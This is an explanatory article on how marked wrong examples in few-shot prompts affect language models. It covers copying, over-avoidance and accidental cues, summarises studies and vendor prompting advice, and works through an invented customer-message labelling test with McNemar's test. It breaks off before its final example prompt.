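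Language models only partly match this pattern. Command R lost accuracy when its prompt contained wrong answers, as a weak student might, but Titan, a much weaker model, gained. Explaining the errors did not help Command R, whose score on GSM8K fell from 60.5% to 56.7% when the prompt included GPT-4's explanations along with the wrong answers.

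## How marked wrong examples mislead

Command R's losses show that a wrong answer can do harm even when the prompt labels it as wrong, but they don't show why. The invented prompt about customer messages lets us tell several causes apart. Its first line labels "The app won't open since this morning" URGENT. Its second line gives "The app won't open the colour menu since this morning" the same label but marks it "(wrong)", because that customer can still use the rest of the service.

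The second line can mislead a model in four ways. The model may learn an accidental difference between the lines, such as the wrong one being longer. It may ignore the mark and answer URGENT for a similar message. It may apply the mark too broadly and avoid URGENT for any message that resembles the line, which is called over-avoidance. Finally, the extra mention of URGENT may make that answer more probable for every message. The table shows which answer each fault favours for four new messages. A dash means the fault has no effect, because the message resembles neither line.

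| New message | Correct label | Learns "short means urgent" | Copies | Over-avoids | Favours the named label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The app won't open at all" | URGENT | URGENT | URGENT | ROUTINE | URGENT |
| "The app won't open the export window" | ROUTINE | URGENT | URGENT | ROUTINE | URGENT |
| "I can't log in on my phone, my laptop or my work computer" | URGENT | ROUTINE | – | – | URGENT |
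| "How do I change the profile picture that other people see?" | ROUTINE | ROUTINE | – | – | URGENT |

Only over-avoidance makes the model mislabel the first message. Copying makes it mislabel the second, while over-avoidance leads it to the right label for a bad reason. A company that tested its prompt only on complaints about minor features would therefore give a perfect score to a model that also dismisses "The app won't open at all".

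### Learning an accidental difference

A mark shows that an answer is wrong but not what is wrong with it. The model has to infer the fault from the differences between the wrong answers and the right ones, and there are often many. The wrong chain always comes after the right one in Chia and colleagues' prompts and always comes first in Alazraki and colleagues' prompts, so position alone is enough to tell the answers apart. Scrambled chains provide another cue, because their numbers don't match the sentences around them. A model that relied on either cue could sort the answers in the prompt without learning anything about arithmetic.

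The measurements of such cues come from correct examples. The colour-menu line is three words longer than its partner, about the difference that biased a model on one of Schoch and Ji's datasets. That bias generally took about eight examples to appear, so one pair probably teaches a model little about length, but eight pairs in which the wrong answer is always longer might teach it more. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have tested whether a model learns length or position cues from marked wrong answers.

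The closest test is a preliminary experiment in *No Need for Explanations* (2025), another version of Alazraki and colleagues' paper. Some prompts gave Command R+ two correct solutions to each example question, and others gave it one right and one wrong. The model then had to judge whether new solutions were correct, a task where learning from mistakes should help most. The mixed prompts had a consistent advantage over the whole set of tests, but on GSM8K the wrong solutions did not help the model judge. That result could mean that the model sorted the examples by a superficial cue, or that it learned nothing from the errors. The model also had to judge without reasoning first, which the researchers later changed.

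The risk should be greater when the wrong example is long. A failed agent run can contain many steps, and any of them might have caused the failure. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) tested two ways of giving agents lessons from their earlier runs on the benchmarks PlanCraft and ScienceWorld. Both methods worked better with lessons from failed runs than with lessons from successful ones, and best with both. But the method that stores lessons without the evidence behind them also had its highest rate of regression, the paper's measure of harm from memory, when it used failed runs alone (9.3% on PlanCraft and 9.4% on ScienceWorld). One likely reason is that some lessons identify the wrong step as the cause, and an agent that has only the lesson can't check it.

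### Reusing the marked answer

Wrong answers in a prompt strongly pull a model towards repeating them when nothing marks them as wrong, and a mark has to overcome this pull. Lyu and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-J in 2022, and *Pigeonholing* found it in much stronger models. The researchers put a wrong answer into the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's own earlier reply. Performance fell by 38% in maths and 40% in coding for models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For maths problems that a model always solved, the wrong answer was a random whole number from 0 to 100, so the mistake did not have to be tempting. Repeating the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least another 14%.

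Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how well it does so in six small instruction-trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. The setting is an agent that calls a tool, gets an error message and must try again. Each test fixes a failed call, such as one with a missing argument or a misspelt tool name, and compares its probability before the attempt with its probability after the prompt has recorded the call and the error. The difference is the corrective gain:

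G = log P(failed call | before) − log P(failed call | after)

G is positive when the error message makes the failed call less probable, as intended. G was negative for all six models, both on simulated tool calls and on repairing programs with real error output. On average, each fragment of the failed call became about 2.8 times as probable, and the increase appeared in at least 90% of individual cases. Among four candidate calls, the failed one's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models wrote the most probable continuation, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure.

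Gumaan then separated the effect of the copied text from the effect of the error message. A third version of the prompt recorded the same call with a neutral reply, which acknowledged the call without reporting success or failure. This splits the change in log-probability into two terms:

- copying term = log P(call | recorded with neutral reply) − log P(call | before)
- mark term = log P(call | recorded with error) − log P(call | recorded with neutral reply)

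Suppose the log-probability of the failed call is −5.0 before the attempt, −2.0 after it if the reply is neutral, and −2.3 if the reply is an error (invented numbers). The copying term is then +3.0 and the mark term is −0.3. The error makes the call less likely than a neutral reply would, but the net change is +2.7, so the call is about 15 times as probable as before the attempt.

In the real data, the copying term accounted for 83% of the harm. The mark term was small. It was negative for program repair, where the error messages pushed the models slightly away from the failed code, and positive for tool calls, where explaining the error means naming the tool and its argument again. Replacing the exact call with a short description of what had failed removed 76% of the effect and stopped the exact repetitions, further evidence that the copied text was the main cause. Adding an instruction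 not to repeat the call did not help.

These are very small models, and Gumaan found that the copying term improved with size. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, got a more encouraging result from Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. When the prompt contained the model's previous wrong answer, adding feedback about it cut the rate of repeating that answer from 62.8% to 35.9%, averaged over one maths and two coding benchmarks. The feedback was only whether the answer was correct, plus the failed tests for code.

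This comparison corresponds to Gumaan's mark term, because the wrong answer is in the prompt both times. So in models of 7 to 8 billion weights, a mark has a large effect, but more than a third of the answers still repeated the mistake. The comparison doesn't show whether the record (the wrong answer plus feedback) led to fewer repeats than an empty prompt. Indirect evidence suggests that the record helped. Over 24 attempts per problem, Chen and colleagues' method solved 80.8% of problems with Qwen3-8B, against 77.4% for independent attempts, and 84.5% against 78.2% with Olmo. The method also clears the record every five attempts, because an earlier answer can keep the model on the same approach.

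A model can reuse patterns from a wrong example as well as its final answer. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 kept a small library of written strategies during a run of 200 tasks. The researchers gave the model failed attempts, each with its wrong output, and expected it to remove bad strategies. Instead, it turned recurring patterns from the failed code into new strategies. The library ended with five entries, two of which paraphrased the same fictional rule. This was a single run, but GPT-5.4 is far stronger than the other models in these tests.

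In all these cases, the wrong answer belongs to the problem the model is working on or to the model's own earlier work, whereas in a few-shot prompt it belongs to a different question. The pull towards it should then depend on how similar the two questions are, as it does for unmarked examples, but this is an inference.

### Rejecting a good answer

Over-avoidance is the least studied of the four faults. The clearest sign of it is in *When Silence Is Golden*, where a prompt with only wrong examples made a small Qwen model decline more questions that it should have answered. But a model can decline many different questions in the same way, so this result doesn't show whether a model avoids a particular answer on questions that resemble a marked example.

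In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) tested prompts containing many answers marked as wrong. The model sorted customer requests by intent without seeing a list of the permitted labels. It guessed a label for each request, and later prompts showed the request, the guess and whether the guess was right. The feedback on a wrong guess, such as "The answer 'verify top up' is wrong! You can do better!", never gave the correct label.

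The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, in per cent, on new requests after 10,000 guesses. One version of the prompt contained as many earlier cases as would fit, and the other contained a random tenth of them.

| Cases kept in the prompt | 77 banking intents, all cases | 77 banking intents, random tenth | 150 general intents, all cases | 150 general intents, random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
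| Right guesses only | 64.8 | 66.0 | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| Right and wrong guesses, marked | 18.4 | 45.8 | 17.0 | 58.2 |
| Wrong guesses only, marked | 6.0 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 20.8 |
| Right and wrong guesses, no marks | 3.4 | 30.8 | 5.6 | 38.8 |

Marking the wrong guesses helped somewhat, since accuracy was lower in every column when they were left unmarked. But removing them altogether worked much better.

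Part of the reason is that a marked wrong guess gives very little information when there are many labels. If 77 labels are equally likely, learning the right one gives log2(77), or about 6.3 bits, while ruling out one wrong label gives only log2(77 ÷ 76), or about 0.02 bits. This explains why the wrong guesses add little, but not why they do harm. They may crowd out better examples. With both kinds of guess in the prompt, the model made 8,624 errors in its 10,000 guesses on the banking task, so most of the record was mistakes. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because a random tenth of the record always fitted into the prompt and the wrong guesses still lowered accuracy by 20 points.

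The rest could be copying, where the model reuses a label marked as wrong, or over-avoidance, where it rejects the correct label because that label was wrong for a similar request. Both lower accuracy, and Monea and colleagues did not count them separately.

*The Value of Being Wrong* offers some evidence that over-avoidance is not severe when the prompt also contains right answers. Its prompts include past cases in which the model's first guess, or a similar one, was a mistake. When the first guess is right, these cases are all evidence against the right answer, so an over-avoiding model should abandon it. On VizWiz, a set of everyday questions about photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 68.7% correctly without examples, so most of its first guesses were right. With the method, it answered 83.4% correctly. The paper gives only the overall score, so some right guesses may still have become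 wrong, but more wrong guesses must have become right.

A model might plausibly label "The app won't open at all" ROUTINE, though there is no direct evidence that it would. Both lines of the prompt fit the rule that a message is routine if other words come between "won't open" and the end of the complaint, and one marked line doesn't exclude it. A model that adopted this rule would dismiss a customer who had written "at all" for emphasis.

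### Naming the unwanted answer

A marked wrong example must quote the answer it warns against. Two studies suggest that quoting an unwanted word can make a model more likely to use it, but both tested direct instructions rather than worked examples.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts, each with one natural one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is" followed by a blank. The prompts were idioms, facts, common-sense statements, descriptions and surreal sentences, in equal numbers. Rana measured the probability of the expected word, P0, then added an instruction not to use that word and sampled 16 answers per prompt, or 40,000 in total.

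| Probability of the word without the ban (P0) | Answers that used it despite the ban |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 43.9% |

The fitted curve, p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P0)), gives about 6% for a word with P0 = 0.1 and about 39% for a word with P0 = 0.9. Individual prompts vary widely around the curve.

The ban therefore usually worked, even for the most expected words, which would otherwise have appeared in at least four answers out of five. Rana also compared the word's probability with and without the ban to see how often the ban backfired. The ban raised the probability in 27.2% of the 624 prompts where the model's most probable answer still broke the ban, and in 12.8% of the other 1,876. In total, it backfired in about 410 prompts, or one in six. The increases mattered most for unlikely words.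 Among prompts where the model broke the ban and P0, the word's probability without the ban, was below 0.2, the ban raised the probability by 0.41 on average. Some of this increase is expected, because the model could break the ban on these prompts only if the word had become probable. In 39.9% of the failures, the ban lowered the probability noticeably, but not enough to keep the word out of the answer.

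Rana also traced where the ban takes effect by running the prompt with the ban and replacing the model's internal state, one layer at a time, with its state from the run without the ban. Replacing the state in early layers changed nothing. On prompts where the ban had worked, replacing it in the last two of the 28 layers raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 and 0.38, which undid part of the ban's effect. On prompts where the ban had failed, late replacements lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had moved the late layers towards the forbidden word. Attention did not explain the difference, since the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

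The study covers one model and one-word answers. Rana corrected several errors in the method in a second version and reran every experiment, so the figures in the first version are out of date.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, on 5,000 prompts built from templates. Each prompt named a topic, such as farm animals, and told the model not to mention a related word, such as "sheep". The researchers then added up to 1,024 fragments of text. These were about the topic, or were grammatical filler, or repeated what came before. They then measured the probability of the forbidden word.

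Rebound here is the difference, in bits, between the word's log-probability after a given amount of extra text and its average log-probability after the longest texts. If the word has a probability of 1 in 100 straight after the instruction and 1 in 800 after the longest text, the rebound is log2(8) = 3 bits. On average, rebound was strongest when the extra text was about the topic and weakest when it was repetition. For Llama 3 8B, the total rebound over all text lengths was 2.83 with topical text and 0.31 with repetition. GPT-OSS-20B showed almost no rebound.

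This measure can't show that the instruction made the word more likely than having no instruction would have. A model is more likely to produce a word it has just read than one it read a thousand fragments earlier, whether the prompt banned or recommended it. Mann and colleagues also define a score that compares the ban with a matched prompt that lacks it, but the rebound figures they emphasise don't use that score. The study measures probabilities instead of written answers, and covers only English words that form a single fragment.

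The two studies also differ on where in the model the problem arises. Mann and colleagues switched off the attention heads of Llama 3 8B one at a time and found that 15 to 20 of more than 1,000 typically accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The heads that strengthened the forbidden word most were in the middle layers. In Rana's model, the outcomes diverge in the last six layers, and the feed-forward networks, which process one position at a time, contribute more than attention. The models and measures differ, so both accounts may be right.

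Applying these results to worked examples requires some inference, because a ban rules out an answer entirely, while "(wrong)" rejects one label for one message. A labelling prompt also has to mention every label somewhere, so one more appearance of URGENT probably matters little. It may matter more when the wrong example is a paragraph in an unwanted style, which puts phrases into the prompt that the model might not otherwise have used. In Rana's curve, suppression fails most often for the answers a model already favours. This is a concern for worked examples because prompt writers usually choose wrong examples that show mistakes the model tends to make.

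### Why near misses can be the best examples

Winston's 1970 program has none of these problems, and near misses are the most useful examples for it. The program learned concepts such as "arch" from a sequence of labelled block structures. It began with a description of one real arch, in which two upright blocks stand apart and support a third. A teacher then showed it a structure labelled as not an arch, in which the third block lay on the ground. The program found one difference from its description, the missing support, so it recorded that the uprights must support the top block. The next non-arch had uprights that touched, and the program recorded that they must not touch. It learned from another real arch, with a wedge on top, that the shape of the top piece could vary.

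Right examples alone could not have taught it the two requirements. Every real arch has a supported top, but every arch in the lessons might also have been red, and the arches alone don't show which of these features matters. A single near miss shows whether one feature matters.

The program also had three advantages over a language model reading a prompt. It always treated the teacher's labels as correct, it had no tendency to produce the near miss afterwards, and it described examples using a short list of relations, such as "supports" and "touches", that Winston had chosen in advance. The colour-menu line shows why this list matters. It differs from its partner only in the words "the colour menu", so a learner that took the difference literally would conclude that urgent messages must not mention a colour menu. To label the message about the export window correctly, the learner has to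 describe the difference as "one part of the app", a description that isn't in the prompt.

The earlier calculation about rules can also cover a model that sometimes ignores the mark. The intended rule started with a weight of 0.6 and the "won't open" shortcut with 0.4, and under either rule one label in ten was a mistake. Suppose the model takes the mark into account with probability m and otherwise treats URGENT as the correct label for the colour-menu message. The line has a probability of 0.9m + 0.1(1 − m) under the intended rule and 0.1m + 0.9(1 − m) under the shortcut. The last column gives the probability of URGENT for the message about the export window, which was 0.42 before the line was added.

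| Chance that the mark registers (m) | Weight of the intended rule | Probability of URGENT for the export window |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 0.0 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The near miss helps when m is above one half, but below that it strengthens the shortcut it was meant to rule out. The numbers are invented, but the point doesn't depend on them. A near miss is informative because the candidate rules disagree about it, which is also why it does the most damage when the model overlooks the mark.

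This danger disappears if the prompt gives the near miss its correct label. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested that design on GPT-3.5-Turbo in *Comparable Demonstrations Are Important in In-Context Learning*. Their examples were pairs of correctly labelled texts, an original and a version that a person had edited as little as possible to reverse its label. One pair was "I like this movie, I never get tired of watching it", labelled positive, and "I hate this movie, I am very tired of watching it", labelled negative.

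Researchers first asked the model to work out the instruction behind four labelled film reviews, to show what rule it had inferred. They collected 100 answers for each way of choosing examples and judged them by hand. Random examples often led to instructions that were too narrow, such as judging a "review of comedy", or too vague, such as giving "an overall evaluation". Examples chosen because their subjects were similar did surprisingly badly, and edited pairs did best by a wide margin.

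They then measured accuracy on 500 questions from each of six datasets. The table shows the results, in per cent, for prompts with 12 examples. The examples came from IMDb film reviews for the first three columns and from SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, for the last three, so the columns for other datasets test whether the rule carries over to new material.

| Choice of examples | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
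|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.6 | 91.0 | 85.4 | 74.4 | 70.3 | 73.7 |
| Nearest to the question | 96.3 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 75.8 | 71.9 | 74.9 |
| Random edited pairs | 95.4 | 94.4 | 90.8 | 77.2 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| Nearest edited pairs | 96.4 | 93.8 | 90.2 | 77.3 | 72.7 | 74.8 |

The pairs made no difference on film reviews, but they beat random examples by 5.4 points on Amazon reviews, about 27 questions out of 500, and by 3.4 points on Yelp reviews. We would expect this pattern if the pairs keep the model from relying on shortcuts, because a shortcut specific to film reviews does no harm until the questions change. The gains on sentence pairs were smaller, at most 2.8 points. With only four examples, the advantage on Amazon reviews was 3.2 points.

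Qiu and colleagues found that edited but correct examples can lower accuracy, especially in smaller models, on harder tasks and when a larger share of the examples is edited. Fan and colleagues always pair an edited example with its original, so only half of their examples are edited. But the evidence for pairs comes from a single 2023 model, and someone has to edit the examples by hand.

### Two kinds of closeness

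The arguments for and against near misses may concern different kinds of closeness. A wrong example can be close to the right example beside it, which leaves fewer possible explanations for the error. It can also be close to the question, which can lead the model to copy or avoid its answer. Winston's argument is about the first kind, and the copying results are about the second.

On this account, the four combinations should behave as follows.

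| | Unlike the question | Much like the question |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from its right partner in one detail | Teaches the rule, with little copying | Teaches the rule, but invites copying and over-avoidance |
| Differs in many details | Teaches little, and may teach an accidental cue | Teaches little and invites copying |

In Mo and colleagues' tests of marked wrong examples, nearly right answers worked better than random wrong ones, and the random ones also made the results less stable. The method chose the nearly right answers without regard to the new question.

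No published experiment seems to vary the second kind for marked wrong examples while keeping the first constant, so the account remains a hypothesis. *The Value of Being Wrong* makes the closest comparison. On OK-VQA, a set of questions about images that need general knowledge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 43.2% with right examples only. Adding random past mistakes, each shown with its correct answer, left the score at 42.9%. Adding past mistakes that resembled the model's likely answer to the new question raised it to 47.8%. On a bird-naming task, the three scores were 81.2%, 81.2% and 82.6%. Closeness helped on both tasks, though it should have hurt if the model simply copied nearby mistakes. But these mistakes were close to the model's guess and not necessarily to the question, and the model saw the correct answers, so copying those would not have repeated the error.

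In Fan and colleagues' last row, choosing single examples near the question lowered the score on Yelp reviews by 7.2 points compared with random ones, while choosing edited pairs near it raised the score by 2.8. A pair puts both labels at almost the same distance from the question, so copying from the nearest text favours neither label consistently. A marked wrong example without its correction, such as the colour-menu line, lacks this balance. The only label attached to the nearest text is URGENT, so only the mark discourages the model from copying it.

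A direct test would pair each marked wrong example with a right one that differs in one detail, and place the wrong examples either near the question or far from it. It would include some questions for which the answer marked wrong in the example is also wrong, and some for which it is right. Errors on the first kind would measure copying, and errors on the second would measure over-avoidance. A single accuracy figure could hide both, because a change that reduces one may increase the other by the same amount.

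## How to write and test a set of examples

The companies that sell access to models publish advice on writing prompts. They agree that examples should vary but disagree about how often a prompt needs any. They give almost no measurements, so a company that wants to know whether the colour-menu line helps will have to test it.

### What the developers advise

Google recommends examples most strongly. Its guide to the Gemini models, *Prompt design strategies*, recommends including them in every prompt and adds that clear examples can even replace the instructions. The 2025 version also states that showing a pattern to follow works better than showing one to avoid, and illustrates this with two prompts about haiku. The first pairs the instruction "Don't end haikus with a question" with a poem that ends "Don't you enjoy them?" The second pairs "Always end haikus with an assertion" with the same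 poem, its last line changed to "A joy to write".

The guide doesn't include a model's response to either prompt. The prompts differ in the instruction and the poem, so a difference in results wouldn't show that the wrong example caused it. Google's 2026 version, which covers Gemini 3, leaves out the haiku passage but still recommends examples in every prompt. Google Cloud advises pairing examples with instructions, which conflicts with the guide's view that clear examples can replace instructions.

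Another illustration in the Gemini guide does include the model's answers. The model has to choose the better of two explanations of how snow forms. With no examples it picks the longer one, and after two examples that favour short explanations it picks the shorter one. The short explanation comes second in one example and first in the other, so the model can't be choosing by position. This is only one question, but the examples are well designed. They deliberately teach a rule about length, and Schoch and Ji showed that examples can also teach such a rule by accident.

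Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, written when Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were among the company's newest models, recommends three to five examples. They should closely resemble the real use but vary enough that the model doesn't pick up an unintended pattern. These two aims can conflict, since close examples are also the easiest for the model to copy. The guide also advises telling the model what to do instead of what not to do, for instance asking for flowing paragraphs instead of banning Markdown. A newer version, covering Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, repeats the advice on variety and positive instructions.

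Anthropic's most direct comment on wrong examples is in *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, which says that positive examples "tend to be more effective" for getting shorter answers than negative examples or instructions about what to avoid. A passage on web design suggests why. The model tends to choose cream backgrounds. Telling it not to use cream usually moves it to another fixed palette, while describing the wanted colours works reliably. The ban rules out one option without indicating what to choose instead, much as "100 (wrong)" rules out only one answer to a sum.

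Elsewhere, Anthropic is less favourable to examples. In November 2025, it wrote that examples aren't always necessary, and that writers should keep unwanted patterns out of them because its newer models pay very close attention to the details of examples. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reports that giving agents examples of tool use now limits the newest models to a narrow range of approaches, and recommends designing clearer tools instead. For example, a model can partly infer how to use a to-do tool from its permitted statuses, "pending", "in_progress" and "completed".

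OpenAI has usually advised starting without examples. In early 2025, it recommended this for its o-series reasoning models, adding that any examples should match the instructions very closely. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quoted this advice and found it interesting because he considered examples the most powerful prompting tip he knew. The advice is still online in OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, now under "Legacy APIs". OpenAI also has a help page that recommends starting with no examples for its models in general, then trying a few, then fine-tuning.

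OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, updated for GPT-5.5, is more positive and suggests a handful of examples with a diverse range of inputs. Its sample prompt has three product reviews, one for each label. The only review labelled "Negative" is about customer service and the other two are about the product, so the examples also fit the rule that complaints about service are negative. The word "Negative" makes that misreading unlikely, but a label whose meaning only the prompt's writer knew would not.

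The most useful criterion is in OpenAI's 2026 guide *Using GPT-5.6*, which advises keeping examples that express a product requirement or correct a measured gap. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, for models released in November 2026, gives no advice on few-shot examples.

Two of these pages do include results. In a sample of OpenAI's own tests on coding agents, leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and cut costs by 33 to 67%. Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Both companies cut instructions and other material along with examples, so neither result shows the effect of cutting examples alone. The disagreements may partly reflect different tasks, since an example that sets a format may help while an example of tool use gets in the way.

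### Building the test questions

A test needs questions with known answers, none of which appear in the prompt. Real customer messages show how the prompt will do in practice, but they may include few cases on which the intended rule and a shortcut disagree. The company should write extra questions for each shortcut it suspects, including some that are urgent and some that are routine. These are invented examples:

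| Suspected shortcut | Urgent message it gets wrong | Routine message it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Won't open" means urgent | "Every login attempt gives an error" | "The app won't open the calendar" |
| Short means urgent | "Since the update I get a blank screen on my phone and my laptop, whatever I try" | "Can I change the font?" |
| Naming a part of the app means routine | "The app won't open the login page" | "Do students get a discount?" |

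A single message can expose more than one shortcut, so the company should write several messages for each cell and check that they don't all share another feature. It should also score these messages separately, because mixing many of them into the real ones would make the overall accuracy a poor estimate of everyday performance.

The company should then decide which questions are near the marked wrong example, either by taking those with the highest cosine similarity to it or by having someone pick them by hand. It has to do this before seeing any results, or it may be tempted to choose the questions the model got wrong. The group should include both urgent and routine messages, so that the company can tell over-avoidance from copying.

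### The prompts to compare

The basic test compares a prompt with no examples, a prompt with only right examples, and a prompt with the same right examples plus a wrong one marked as wrong. The instruction and model version must stay the same across all three. OpenAI recommends fixing the exact version, called a snapshot, because even snapshots from the same model family can give different results.

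Two further prompts help explain any gain. One replaces the marked wrong example with an extra right example of about the same length, because Alazraki and colleagues found that extra right examples produced most of the largest gains they had seen from wrong ones. The other keeps the wrong example's text but corrects its label. If either prompt does as well as the one with the wrong example, there is little reason to show the model a wrong answer.

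The next step is to remove one example at a time and measure how much the error rate changes without it, which is the example's utility. With eight right examples and one wrong one, this takes ten prompts (the full set and nine with one example missing), or 2,000 answers for 200 questions. For whole prompts, OpenAI suggests a version that takes fewer runs, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and repeating the same tests.

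The order of the examples needs a separate test. The wrong example can go first, in the middle or last, and if it is paired with a right example, the two can swap places. A gain that appears in only one order is a poor reason to keep the wrong example.

The company should also rewrite the wrong example so that it is unlike any question customers are likely to ask. "The falling snow in the winter theme has stopped", with URGENT marked as wrong, still shows that losing a minor feature isn't urgent, but few customers will write anything like it. The comparison should use the original near group. If accuracy on that group recovers, the old example's resemblance to those questions probably caused the loss. If the gain on the other questions disappears too, the new example no longer teaches what the old one did.

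Repeated runs matter because a model can answer the same question differently each time. OpenAI no longer supports log-probabilities or the temperature setting, which controls randomness, for GPT-6.2, so a tester has to count answers instead of calculating the margin between URGENT and ROUTINE. Running the same prompt twice shows how many answers change by chance. With several runs per question, the tester can use the most common answer, but the runs still count as one question.

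### A worked comparison

Suppose the company tests its prompt on 200 questions, 40 of them similar to the example marked as wrong. These figures are invented. Adding the example raises the number of correct answers from 168 to 172, or from 84% to 86%.

| Questions | Number | Correct without the wrong example | Correct with it | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
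| Near, correct label URGENT | 20 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Near, correct label ROUTINE | 20 | 16 | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| All near questions | 40 | 34 | 26 | 9 | 1 |
| Far questions | 160 | 134 | 146 | 4 | 16 |
| All questions | 200 | 168 | 172 | 13 | 17 |

Accuracy on the near questions falls from 85% to 65%, while accuracy on the far questions rises from 83.75% to 91.25%. The first two rows suggest that over-avoidance causes the loss on the near questions. With the example in the prompt, the model labels 11 of the 20 urgent near messages ROUTINE, up from two. If it were copying the marked answer, it would label more of the routine near messages URGENT.

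Whether the example helps overall depends on how common the near questions are. If they make up a share s of all messages, the change in accuracy in percentage points is

change = 7.5 × (1 − s) − 20 × s

With s = 0.2, as in the test, the change is 6 − 4 = +2. It reaches zero at s = 7.5 ÷ 27.5, or about 0.27, and is negative above that. During an outage, most messages might say that the app won't open, so the example would do the most harm when the labels matter most. A wrong label also does more harm to a customer who can't use the service than to one who asks about a font.

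### A paired significance test

The model answers the same questions with both prompts, so the fair comparison is question by question. Only questions that the model gets right with one prompt and wrong with the other provide evidence about which prompt is better. McNemar's test uses these questions to calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, assuming each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss.

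Let n be the number of questions whose result changed and m the smaller of the two counts of changes. Let C(n, i) be the number of ways to choose i things from n. The exact form of the test gives

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, m)] ÷ 2^n

The value p is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the wrong example made no difference. If the two counts are equal, p is 1.

For the near questions, ten results changed and one of them improved, so n = 10 and m = 1. The sum is 1 + 10 = 11, and p = 2 × 11 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.021. For the far questions, n = 20 and m = 4, so p = 2 × 6,196 ÷ 1,048,576, or about 0.012. For all 200 questions, n = 30 and m = 13, and p is about 0.58.

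The overall gain of four questions could easily be chance, but the loss near the example and the gain far from it are both unlikely to be chance. A company that looked only at the total would conclude that the example does nothing. Researchers often treat p below 0.05 as significant, but the threshold must be lower when there are several tests. A simple correction for two groups halves it to 0.025, and both results are still significant.

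Correcting for multiple tests matters more when the company removes examples one at a time. If none of nine examples has any real effect, nine independent tests at the 0.05 level still have a 37% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Dividing the threshold by nine lowers it to about 0.006. The same problem arises when a writer tries many versions of a prompt and keeps the best, because some of that version's lead will be luck. Testing it on a second set of questions, unused until the end, gives a fairer score.

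Detecting small gains also takes many questions. If about 15% of results change between prompts, as here, the company would need roughly 2,900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points at the 0.05 level. With 200 questions, it can detect large effects like the one in the near group, but it can't tell which of two prompts is better when they differ by a point or two.

### Edits to the wrong example

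If the test shows that a wrong example does harm, the writer can delete or change it. The evidence supports some changes better than others.

| Edit | What the prompt then contains | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite it as a right example | The colour-menu message labelled ROUTINE | Moderate |
| State the rule | "URGENT means the customer cannot use the service at all" | Moderate, mostly indirect |
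| Add the right answer beside it | The message with ROUTINE as right and URGENT as wrong | Mixed |
| Separate it clearly | A section of mistakes, with "Wrong answer:" before each one | Weak |
| Explain the error | "Wrong, because the rest of the app still works" | Weak, but better for style |

Rewriting the line as a right example has the most direct support. Fan and colleagues tested edited pairs, though only on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Google and Anthropic also prefer positive examples, but they give no data. A model may still copy the rewritten line's label for a message about the login page, so a second near miss that mentions the login page and is labeled URGENT would balance it.

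The evidence for stating the rule comes mainly from related experiments, such as Si and colleagues' test of descriptive labels and the written principles in LEAP, which did not help every model. Anthropic also suggests giving the reason for a rule. Instead of "NEVER use ellipses", its guide recommends explaining that a speech program will read the text aloud and can't pronounce them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* reserves words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules with no exceptions. "Never label a complaint about a menu URGENT" would be a bad rule for the company, because a customer may be unable to open any menu.

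Adding the right answer to a wrong example has had mixed results. Chia and colleagues saw large gains over a weak baseline, Alazraki and colleagues saw small ones on average, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense saw losses. If the wrong example has to stay, giving the right answer too makes sense when there are many labels, because marking an answer wrong rules out only one of them.

Anthropic and Google Cloud both recommend putting examples inside tags, but Anthropic says the purpose is to separate examples from instructions, which is a different problem from separating wrong examples from right ones. The closest evidence on that second problem is Liu and colleagues' test of a heading above bad financial advice, which concerned conduct rather than labels.

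The position of the mark may also matter. In the customer-message prompt, "(wrong)" comes after URGENT. A typical language model computes its internal record of each word from that word and the text before it, so the record for URGENT can't contain the mark. An attention head that copies from that position would copy an unmarked answer, and other parts of the model would have to correct it. Writing "Wrong answer:" before the label would avoid this. This reasoning follows from how these models work, but it still needs testing, which is easy to do by comparing the two positions.

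Explaining the error has helped least on maths and information extraction, where Alazraki and colleagues and *LC-ICL* mostly got better results without full explanations. It can help with style, though. Gao and Das got a small gain on a writing task by having GPT-4 describe the difference between a good and a bad example.

Combining the two best-supported edits with the extra near miss gives this prompt:

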